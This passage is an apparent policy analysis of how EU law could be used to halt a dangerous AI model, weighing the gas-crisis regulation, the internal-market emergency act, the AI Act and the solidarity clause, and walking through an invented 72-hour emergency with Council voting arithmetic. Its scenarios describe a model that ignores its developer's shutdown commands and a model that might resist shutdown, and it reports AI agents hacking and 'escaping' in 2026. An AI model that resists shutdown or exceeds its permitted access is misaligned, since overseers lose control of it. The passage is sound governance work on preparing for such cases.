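The Commission proposed the regulation on 20 July 2022, ministers agreed on it six days later, and it became law on 5 August. Each member state was to do its best to use 15 per cent less gas between August and the following March than its average over the previous five years. If supplies became critically short, the Council could declare a "Union alert" by qualified majority, which would make the 15 per cent cut mandatory. The Commission could propose an alert on its own initiative, and had to propose one if five member states that had declared national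 alerts requested it.

The Commission originally wanted to declare the alert itself, but governments kept that decision for the Council. They would probably insist on the same for AI.

They also negotiated exceptions. Ireland, Cyprus and Malta were exempt from the mandatory target as long as they had no direct connection to another member state's gas network, since gas they saved could not reach anyone else. Other countries could ask for a smaller cut if, for example, they had filled their gas stores early or their industry needed gas as a raw material.

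The Council never had to declare an alert. Gas consumption fell by 17.7 per cent over the period, according to the EU's statistical office, although high prices and a mild winter probably caused much of the drop. The regulation expired in March 2024 after one extension.

An AI version could also work in two stages. In the first, governments would identify the large data centres on their territory, make sure someone had the legal power to shut down a model there, and agree on how to do it. If a developer then lost control of a model, the Commission would propose an alert and ministers would vote only on whether to declare it. They might do so within a day, because the legal text would already exist.

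The comparison has limits. Meters showed whether a country had cut its gas use by 15 per cent, and a country that reached only 12 per cent still helped its neighbours. But a halt that covered most but not all copies of the AI might achieve very little. Exceptions would also be much more damaging, because an island with no gas pipeline to its neighbours is still connected to them by the internet.

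It is also doubtful whether the Council could use Article 122 to prepare for an AI emergency that has not started. The gas regulation responded to an economic situation that already existed. After a summer of AI incidents, the Commission could perhaps argue that AI has created such a situation too. But a permanent shutdown power would look like ordinary legislation, which would require the Parliament's agreement and probably a different treaty article.

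### The internal market emergency law

Regulation (EU) 2024/2747, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, is mainly meant to stop governments from obstructing each other in a crisis, so it suits an AI emergency less well than its name suggests. The EU wrote it in response to the border closures and mask export bans of 2020. It has applied since 29 May 2026 and covers any sudden crisis, natural or man-made, that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains in the single market.

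The law has a vigilance mode, for a threat that could grow into an emergency, and an emergency mode. The Commission proposes either mode, and the Council activates it for up to six months. A board of national representatives advises the Commission. In an emergency, governments may restrict trade, services or travel only if the restriction is justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and they must remove it when they no longer need it. The Commission can also ask companies about their stocks of important goods or ask them to prioritise certain orders.

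None of this is a power to switch off a model. After an attack, the Commission could ask a manufacturer to prioritise replacement equipment for a damaged hospital. But the law's tools for securing supplies do not cover semiconductors or energy products such as diesel.

EU law might make a national halt slightly harder to defend. Suppose France ordered a cloud company in France to stop running a model that a Belgian hospital relied on. Belgium could complain that France was restricting a cross-border service. France would have to show that it had a real safety reason, that a narrower order would not have worked, and that it was treating French customers the same way. If the model were attacking power grids, France could probably show all of this easily.

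A vague order would be easier to challenge. If a government shut a whole data centre because one customer might be running a copy, hundreds of other businesses could lose their services in several countries. The emergency law gives those businesses' governments good grounds to ask for a more careful order. Waiting for one could still be harmful if nobody knew which server held the copy.

### What remains with the capitals

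National governments would keep most of the physical side of a halt, including warrants, police and emergency instructions to grid operators. They also remain responsible for national security, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could keep its army's own AI system running, but a company could not avoid the Act just because the army was one of its customers. National authorities supervise high-risk AI systems, and according to the European Commission's *Article 83* they can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw one if its provider fails to correct certain formal defects, such as missing technical documentation. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. To get such a model withdrawn, a national AI authority would have to ask the Commission to act, or its government would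 have to use separate powers to protect public security.

### The Hungarian paper

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper whose proposals would go further than any of these laws. The best-known is a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, of experts from the EU. They would join companies' work on the most advanced systems during development and testing, and would assess the risks. According to the news site 444, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, told the Hungarian news agency MTI that the experts could slow or stop a model's development if they judged it too dangerous.

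The same paper proposes the national contact points and security-cleared evaluators that Calea Europeană reported. It would also require laboratories that develop advanced models to have independent evaluators on site, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

Tanács had already told journalists on 4 September, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, that slowing the race to superintelligence might be better for humanity. Qubit's *Lehet, hogy jobbat tenne az emberiségnek, ha lassítanánk a szuperintelligenciáért folyó versenyt* (2026) reported that his government was also approaching American AI companies for help in using their technology. He expected the negotiations to be difficult because people abroad believed that Russian intelligence had moved freely through Hungary's systems for 16 years.

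Hungary therefore wanted access to the most advanced models and a way to stop them. These aims are compatible, but they could conflict in practice because a developer might hesitate to give its best model to a country seeking the power to halt the next one.

### The legal basis it would need

Some of the paper's proposals would need much more new law than others. Governments could name national contact points almost immediately, perhaps on the basis of a Council recommendation. The Commission could also recruit and vet evaluators in advance, since Article 92 already lets it appoint independent experts. Those experts could examine a particular model, but the article does not clearly allow the Commission to station them permanently inside a company's laboratory.

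A power to stop development would need new legislation. The most likely basis is Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to improve the single market and is the main basis of the AI Act. The Commission would have to propose the law, and the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council would have to agree. They would also have to narrow the AI Act's exclusion for research and development, or the new team would have no clear authority before a model's release.

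The Court of Justice has held that a measure under Article 114 must genuinely help the single market to work, for example by preventing national rules that would divide it. Making AI safer would not be enough on its own to justify the law. The Commission could argue that 27 different shutdown rules would make it very difficult to run a data-centre business across Europe. That argument would be stronger once a few governments had started writing such rules.

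The paper's proposal faces a second legal difficulty because FAST would be a team of experts, and EU law restricts how far the Union can give wide discretion to bodies that the treaties do not mention. The problem would mostly disappear if the experts only advised the Commission and the Commission issued the order. But the experts would then have less power than Tanács's description suggests.

Financial regulation offers a useful precedent. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, can temporarily ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The United Kingdom challenged this power, but the Court upheld it in 2014 because the agency could use it only in response to a serious threat that national authorities had failed to address adequately, and had to review each ban regularly. An AI safety agency might be lawful on similar terms.

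Those terms would be harder to write for AI. Financial regulators could learn from the bans and market data of the 2008 crisis. A law on FAST would have to specify which test results justify stopping a training run, and governments have not agreed on any. If the law left that to the experts' general impression, a court could reasonably find that it gave them too much discretion.

The law also would not apply directly to a laboratory in California. The Union could require foreign developers to admit its evaluators if they wanted to sell their models in Europe. Many would probably agree because the European market is large, but some might release their best models elsewhere first. The Commission's July action plan was trying to prepare for that loss of access.

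Such a law would also take time to pass. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption. A short amendment could move faster, but FAST would not help in a 2027 emergency unless the Commission and governments gave it priority soon.

### How leaders responded in Dublin

EU leaders had a chance to do so on 13 November. Vallach's *Magyar v Dubline* reports that, the day before, Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, said in a video from Dublin that AI was a great opportunity and a challenge, and that Europe was far behind. It does not mention his government's proposal to stop dangerous models.

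Infocom (2026) reported that the leaders concentrated on investment, infrastructure and international safeguards. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said that the Union's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards, and suggested pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He also said that public trust requires clear oversight. The reports of the meeting do not mention any agreement on FAST or any other power to halt a model.

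The emphasis on investment is understandable. Europe has few leading AI developers of its own, and the Commission wants to build seven very large AI computing centres with around €30 billion of investment. In October the body running the project postponed the deadline for bids for the second time because governments needed longer to finish their budget procedures, according to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), an Armenian-language report. A leader trying to attract one of these centres might not want to announce in the same week that EU experts could stop the work inside it.

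At their February meeting on AI, EU leaders could ask the Commission to propose a law, but they cannot adopt it themselves.

### How ministers responded in Brussels

By the time digital ministers met on 1 December, two announcements from Anthropic had made the subject more urgent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay repeating his call to slow the development of advanced AI and proposing new laws. The company had also said that unreleased versions of its Claude model had solved some of the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. UA.News described the weaknesses as theoretical, but the case was still relevant because the Commission's powers are least certain before a model is released.

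Tanács told ministers and reporters that the Union should speak with one voice and seek an international agreement. He welcomed Amodei's support for independent evaluators but said that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over the ideas. He thought studies and ministerial declarations would not be enough either.

France came closest to supporting him. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to play an important part in creating a framework and rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for other parts of the world. Estonia's Liisa Pakosta called for a global understanding of new risks such as autonomous weapons and AI-driven propaganda. Neither is reported to have endorsed a European team with the power to stop development.

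Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, said governments should take the American companies' calls for a slowdown seriously, but he did not think the decision was Europe's to make while it was still trying to catch up. His objection has some force, since a halt that applied only in Europe would mostly affect European developers, whose models are probably not the most dangerous. It is a weaker argument against being able to stop an American model already running in Frankfurt.

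Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, said that "legislation is not the solution" and asked for more investment in cybersecurity and an automatic response to threats. Poland has good reason to worry about cyberattacks, and better defences would help no matter what kind of AI was behind them. But an automatic response that disconnected a company's servers would need a legal basis. Virkkunen also focused on cybersecurity and called for strong coordination between governments and industry.

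If the Commission did propose FAST, it could struggle to get enough votes. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. Germany and Poland have about 27 per cent between them, so they would need only one more large country, such as Spain or Italy, and any fourth state to block it. Neither minister has said how his government would vote on a detailed text. They might find it easier to accept a law that let the Commission stop a model only after a confirmed loss of control than one that let experts interrupt ordinary research.

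## A worked example of the first 72 hours

This is an invented case. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, hospitals across Austria lose access to their patient records and card payments start to fail. The cause is a widely used AI model that is out of its developer's control. Copies are running in data centres in Finland, Germany and Ireland, and the developer's shutdown commands have no effect on them. The companies that own the servers can still disconnect the copies, but they want a government order before they cut off paying customers.

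In this example, Lithuania holds the Presidency. Finland will halt its copies at once, Germany will wait for a common line and Ireland will refuse, though in reality any of the three might behave differently. Two assumptions make the case easier for the EU. It starts on a weekday morning, and all three host governments already have a national law that lets them order the disconnection.

### Hour 0: connecting the reports

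Austria's national cyber response team first has to decide whether the hospitals and the banks have the same problem. It works from their early warnings, while the AI Office depends on a report from the developer. If both channels work, officials in Vienna know what has failed and officials in Brussels know which model is responsible, but someone still has to combine that information.

It would be a bad sign if the AI Office first heard about the model from journalists. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even an honest developer might therefore call late. In the invented case, the developer calls at 11 a.m.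 and gives the addresses of the three data centres.

### Hour 6: activating the IPCR

After a call from a cloud company, the Finnish government ordered the disconnection at 1 p.m. Payments in Austria have failed less often since then, but at 2 p.m. the German and Irish copies are still running.

Lithuania now has to decide whether to activate the IPCR, and it chooses information-sharing mode. Every government receives a questionnaire about its legal powers and any copies on its territory, and the first roundtable meets that evening. If the host states return the questionnaire half empty, or Germany learns of the Finnish order from a cloud company's lawyers, the IPCR is not working as intended.

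Separately, the Commission must decide whether to order urgent interim measures against the model's provider under the AI Act, such as keeping the model off the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it do so, and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that on first examination points to a breach of the Act. The Commission can issue the order before opening formal proceedings, whereas a company facing a fine has at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings.

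Hospitals without patient records would easily satisfy the first condition. The second is less certain, because losing control of a model does not by itself prove that the developer broke the law. The developer could also argue that Article 93 of the Act provides only for requests, and that the Commission has therefore given itself a stronger power than the legislators gave it.

To investigate, the Commission can use the same regulation to demand as much access to the model as the developer's own employees have. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without first advertising for experts.

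An interim order could take the model out of ordinary commercial service that afternoon. But the order binds the developer, who cannot reach the copies in Germany and Ireland, so the developer might promise the Commission full compliance while Austria's hospitals were still working on paper.

Six hours would also be very fast by the Commission's recent standards. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' hacking that July, and in early December the Commission was still planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. These matters were less urgent, though, because no hospital was waiting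 for the outcome.

### Hour 24: agreeing on a time

On Wednesday morning, governments receive the first ISAA report. The main decision is when to disconnect the remaining copies. The German and Irish governments must each make it themselves, and the roundtable can only suggest a time.

Germany's hesitation is understandable. Thousands of businesses use the model, the evidence comes mostly from one company, and no minister wants to be the only one who shut it down if the diagnosis is wrong. Expertise is also scarce. Around the time of the Dublin summit, a senior European official admitted that leaders would not pretend to be AI experts, according to Antena 3.

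Finnish officials tell the roundtable that the disconnection worked but also took down an ambulance dispatch system in the same building. German officials check their own data centre for similar connections. That afternoon, ambassadors in Coreper support a joint disconnection at 6 a.m. on Thursday. Germany agrees to it, but Ireland does not.

Austria has asked through the UCPM for medical teams and help moving patients. It has also asked ENISA for cyber responders, but ENISA may not reply until Friday morning. The usual sign of trouble would be neighbours keeping their doctors at home because they fear being next. A less obvious sign would be a host government answering questions about its servers by listing the help it has sent. Germany, for example, could treat fifty Austrian patients while leaving the copies on its servers running.

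### Hour 48: invoking the solidarity clause

Germany disconnects its copies on schedule, 41 hours after Finland. Two hours later, at 8 a.m. on Thursday, the Irish copies are still disrupting Austria's hospitals. The Austrian chancellor decides to invoke Article 222.

The invocation moves the IPCR to full mode, where it must stay until Austria says it no longer needs the clause. The Commission and the High Representative would have to tell the Council that existing instruments cannot disconnect the Irish copies, which would strengthen the case for new emergency law. The Council of the European Union's 2014 decision also allows them to propose measures "in support of a swift response by Member States". Ireland's contributions to the shared reports remain voluntary.

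Ireland gives three reasons for refusing to disconnect the servers: the developer says it will soon regain control, disconnection would interrupt hundreds of other companies, and the data centre shares its power supply with a hospital. If Ireland responds to the invocation of the solidarity clause by sending forty nurses and a statement of solidarity, it has probably met its obligation, even though the servers are still running.

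The table shows what each instrument changes in the three host states.

| Instrument | Finland, which halts at once | Germany, which waits | Ireland, which refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCR roundtable | It comes after the halt, but other governments learn from Finland's mistake | It supplies a common time and political cover, and Germany halts | Ireland has to explain itself to the other governments, but can still refuse |
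| Civil protection request | Finland can ask for satellite links for its ambulances | Germany can help Austria while it waits, which may reduce the pressure to halt | Generators for the hospital would answer one of Ireland's objections |
| Article 222 invocation | It adds little, because Finland has already acted | It comes two hours after the halt; a day earlier, it might have hastened it | Ireland owes Austria help but can choose what kind |

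The roundtable makes the most difference in Germany, although its effect there is hard to judge. Without a common position to wait for, Germany might have kept the copies running all week, or it might have followed Finland on Tuesday afternoon.

The civil protection offer would at least test Ireland's reasons. If generators were outside the hospital and the government still refused, the other states would know that the power supply was not the main obstacle.

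### Hour 72: putting a regulation to the vote

By 8 a.m. on Friday the Commission has proposed an emergency regulation under Article 122 TFEU that would require data-centre operators throughout the EU to disconnect the model. Ministers have to decide whether to adopt it. The regulation would bind the Irish cloud company directly, which the company might welcome because a legal duty would help protect it from customers' compensation claims.

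The freeze on Russian central bank assets in December 2025 suggests how quickly ministers can vote. Ambassadors agreed on the text and started a written vote on 11 December, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). LaPresse's *EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025) reported that ministers adopted it the next day, with 25 governments in favour and two against. This last step took about a day, but the whole process took nine days. Expecting a draft by Friday would be optimistic, and Ireland could delay the decision further by refusing a written vote and making ministers travel to Brussels.

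Some of the asset freeze's wording might also be useful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the freeze largely repeated the reporting duties in the EU's existing sanctions rules. A regulation on the AI model could similarly require cloud companies to report any copies they found.

To pass, the regulation needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for votes in 2026, when the threshold was 293,905,933 people. The Council of the EU updates the figures each January, so a vote in March 2027 would use slightly different ones.

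| | Coalition that passes | Coalition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Austria, Finland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Croatia, Cyprus and Luxembourg | The other 23 member states |
| Against | The other 12, including Ireland | Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland |
| States in favour | 15 | 23 |
| Population in favour | 73.5% | 61.1% |

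The five largest states together have 65.99 per cent of the population, so the first coalition needs only ten more states, of any size. But that gives it exactly the minimum of 15, and if Cyprus withdrew its support the regulation would fail with 14 votes.

In the second coalition, the four opponents have 38.87 per cent of the population, more than the 35 per cent they need to block. The 23 supporters are about 17.5 million people short of the threshold for adoption. Germany could plausibly join the opponents even though it has halted its own copies, because it might not want Brussels to be able to order the next shutdown. All four countries have large data-centre markets, so they would have an interest in the precedent.

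Germany could block the regulation in this case by abstaining, even if it were still undecided. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that an abstention counts as a vote against. If Germany voted in favour, the regulation would pass with 24 states and 79.6 per cent of the population.

Germany, France and Ireland could not block the regulation by themselves, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. The fourth state can be small. If Luxembourg joined them, the regulation would fail by a margin of 1,564 people on the 2026 population figures.

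A vote in favour might not end the matter either. Irish authorities would still have to enforce the regulation if the company ignored it. The company could also challenge it in court and would find some support among legal scholars. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the asset freeze was primarily foreign policy and that the Council had no power to adopt it under an economic article. A data-centre owner could make a similar argument against a security measure targeting an AI model, although failed payments would give the Council a stronger economic justification.

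If the regulation fails, ministers will probably issue a statement calling on all member states to cooperate. Austria would then have to disconnect its own hospitals and banks from the affected networks and wait for Ireland to change its mind.

### If the computers are outside the Union

Now suppose the copies are all in the United States. The damage in Austria is the same, so the reports, the medical teams and the invocation work as before, but no European government can order the disconnection. Within the first six hours, the most useful steps might be for Austria to cut its hospitals' connections to the model and for the High Representative to call the US government.

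Lithuania could invite American officials to the roundtable. They would have their own reasons to act, since the model might attack American hospitals next. But they might be suspicious of a request to shut down an American company's servers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg reported that the planned AI investigations could increase tensions.

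By hour 24, governments could compare ways of blocking traffic from the data centres. At hour 72, ministers could vote on a regulation requiring European network operators to block it everywhere. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland might object less because their data centres could stay open. The regulation could be easier to pass than in the original case, but it would achieve less because the model might find another route. If attacks continued from new addresses after each block, this approach would be failing.

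Norway would be a friendlier host, and it takes part in the UCPM. But it has no obligation to Austria under Article 222 and no vote in the Council, so a halt would still depend on the Norwegian government's consent.

Researchers have not worked out this part of the problem either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which matches types of incident to suitable responses, says that an incident involving distributed copies of an AI would almost certainly cross borders. But it does not discuss international coordination, and lists this as one of its most significant limitations.

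### If a training run has harmed no one

In the second variant, the hospitals and payment systems work normally. A company is training a new model in a single German data centre, and an engineer tells a member of the scientific panel that early tests suggest the finished model might help someone build a biological weapon or resist attempts to shut it down.

Hour 0 is when an official takes the engineer seriously, because there is no outage to mark the start. By hour 6 the Commission could ask the company for documents, but an order to stop would be much harder to justify. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market.

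The Commission may have a little more room to act than that. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the 2026 hacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The same argument could be adapted to a company that ignored alarming test results.

At hour 24 a roundtable could meet because the matter was politically important, but it would spend most of its time discussing whether the engineer was right. A request for medical teams would make no sense. No government could invoke Article 222 at hour 48, and a regulation at hour 72 would have a very weak legal basis.

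The decision would rest with the German government and the company throughout. One advantage over the original case is that a single order could stop the whole run in an afternoon. If Germany refused, the other 26 governments could do little except try to persuade it.

German officials would be hard to persuade without an agreed danger level. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) discusses "if-then commitments", in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. According to the paper, developers' thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The officials could therefore keep making reasonable requests for another test until the training run was over.

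### A checklist for observers

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their emergency plans cover AI, and whether their agencies have agreed how to work together, held AI exercises since 2024, and review incidents afterwards. These criteria are useful to check before an emergency, but a government could meet all four and still leave a dangerous model running.

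The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests why observers should look at the halts themselves. Mobilising institutions was useful in most of their scenarios but decisive in only 4 per cent, while containing a model already in use was decisive in 32 per cent. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated, so a single missing capability could make the response fail. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as illustrative.

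An observer of a real emergency could ask:

1. Did any government halt a copy sooner, or in a different way, because of something it learned from the others?
2. Did governments work from one list of copies, and did anyone outside the host state check that each copy had stopped?
3. How many hours passed between the first national halt and the last?
4. Did generators and medical teams arrive before the disconnections that made them necessary?
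5. When a government refused, did anyone put a binding text to a vote?
6. Did governments agree on who could allow the model to restart?
7. Would the same copies have stopped at the same times if nobody had met in Brussels? If so, the Union only recorded the halts.
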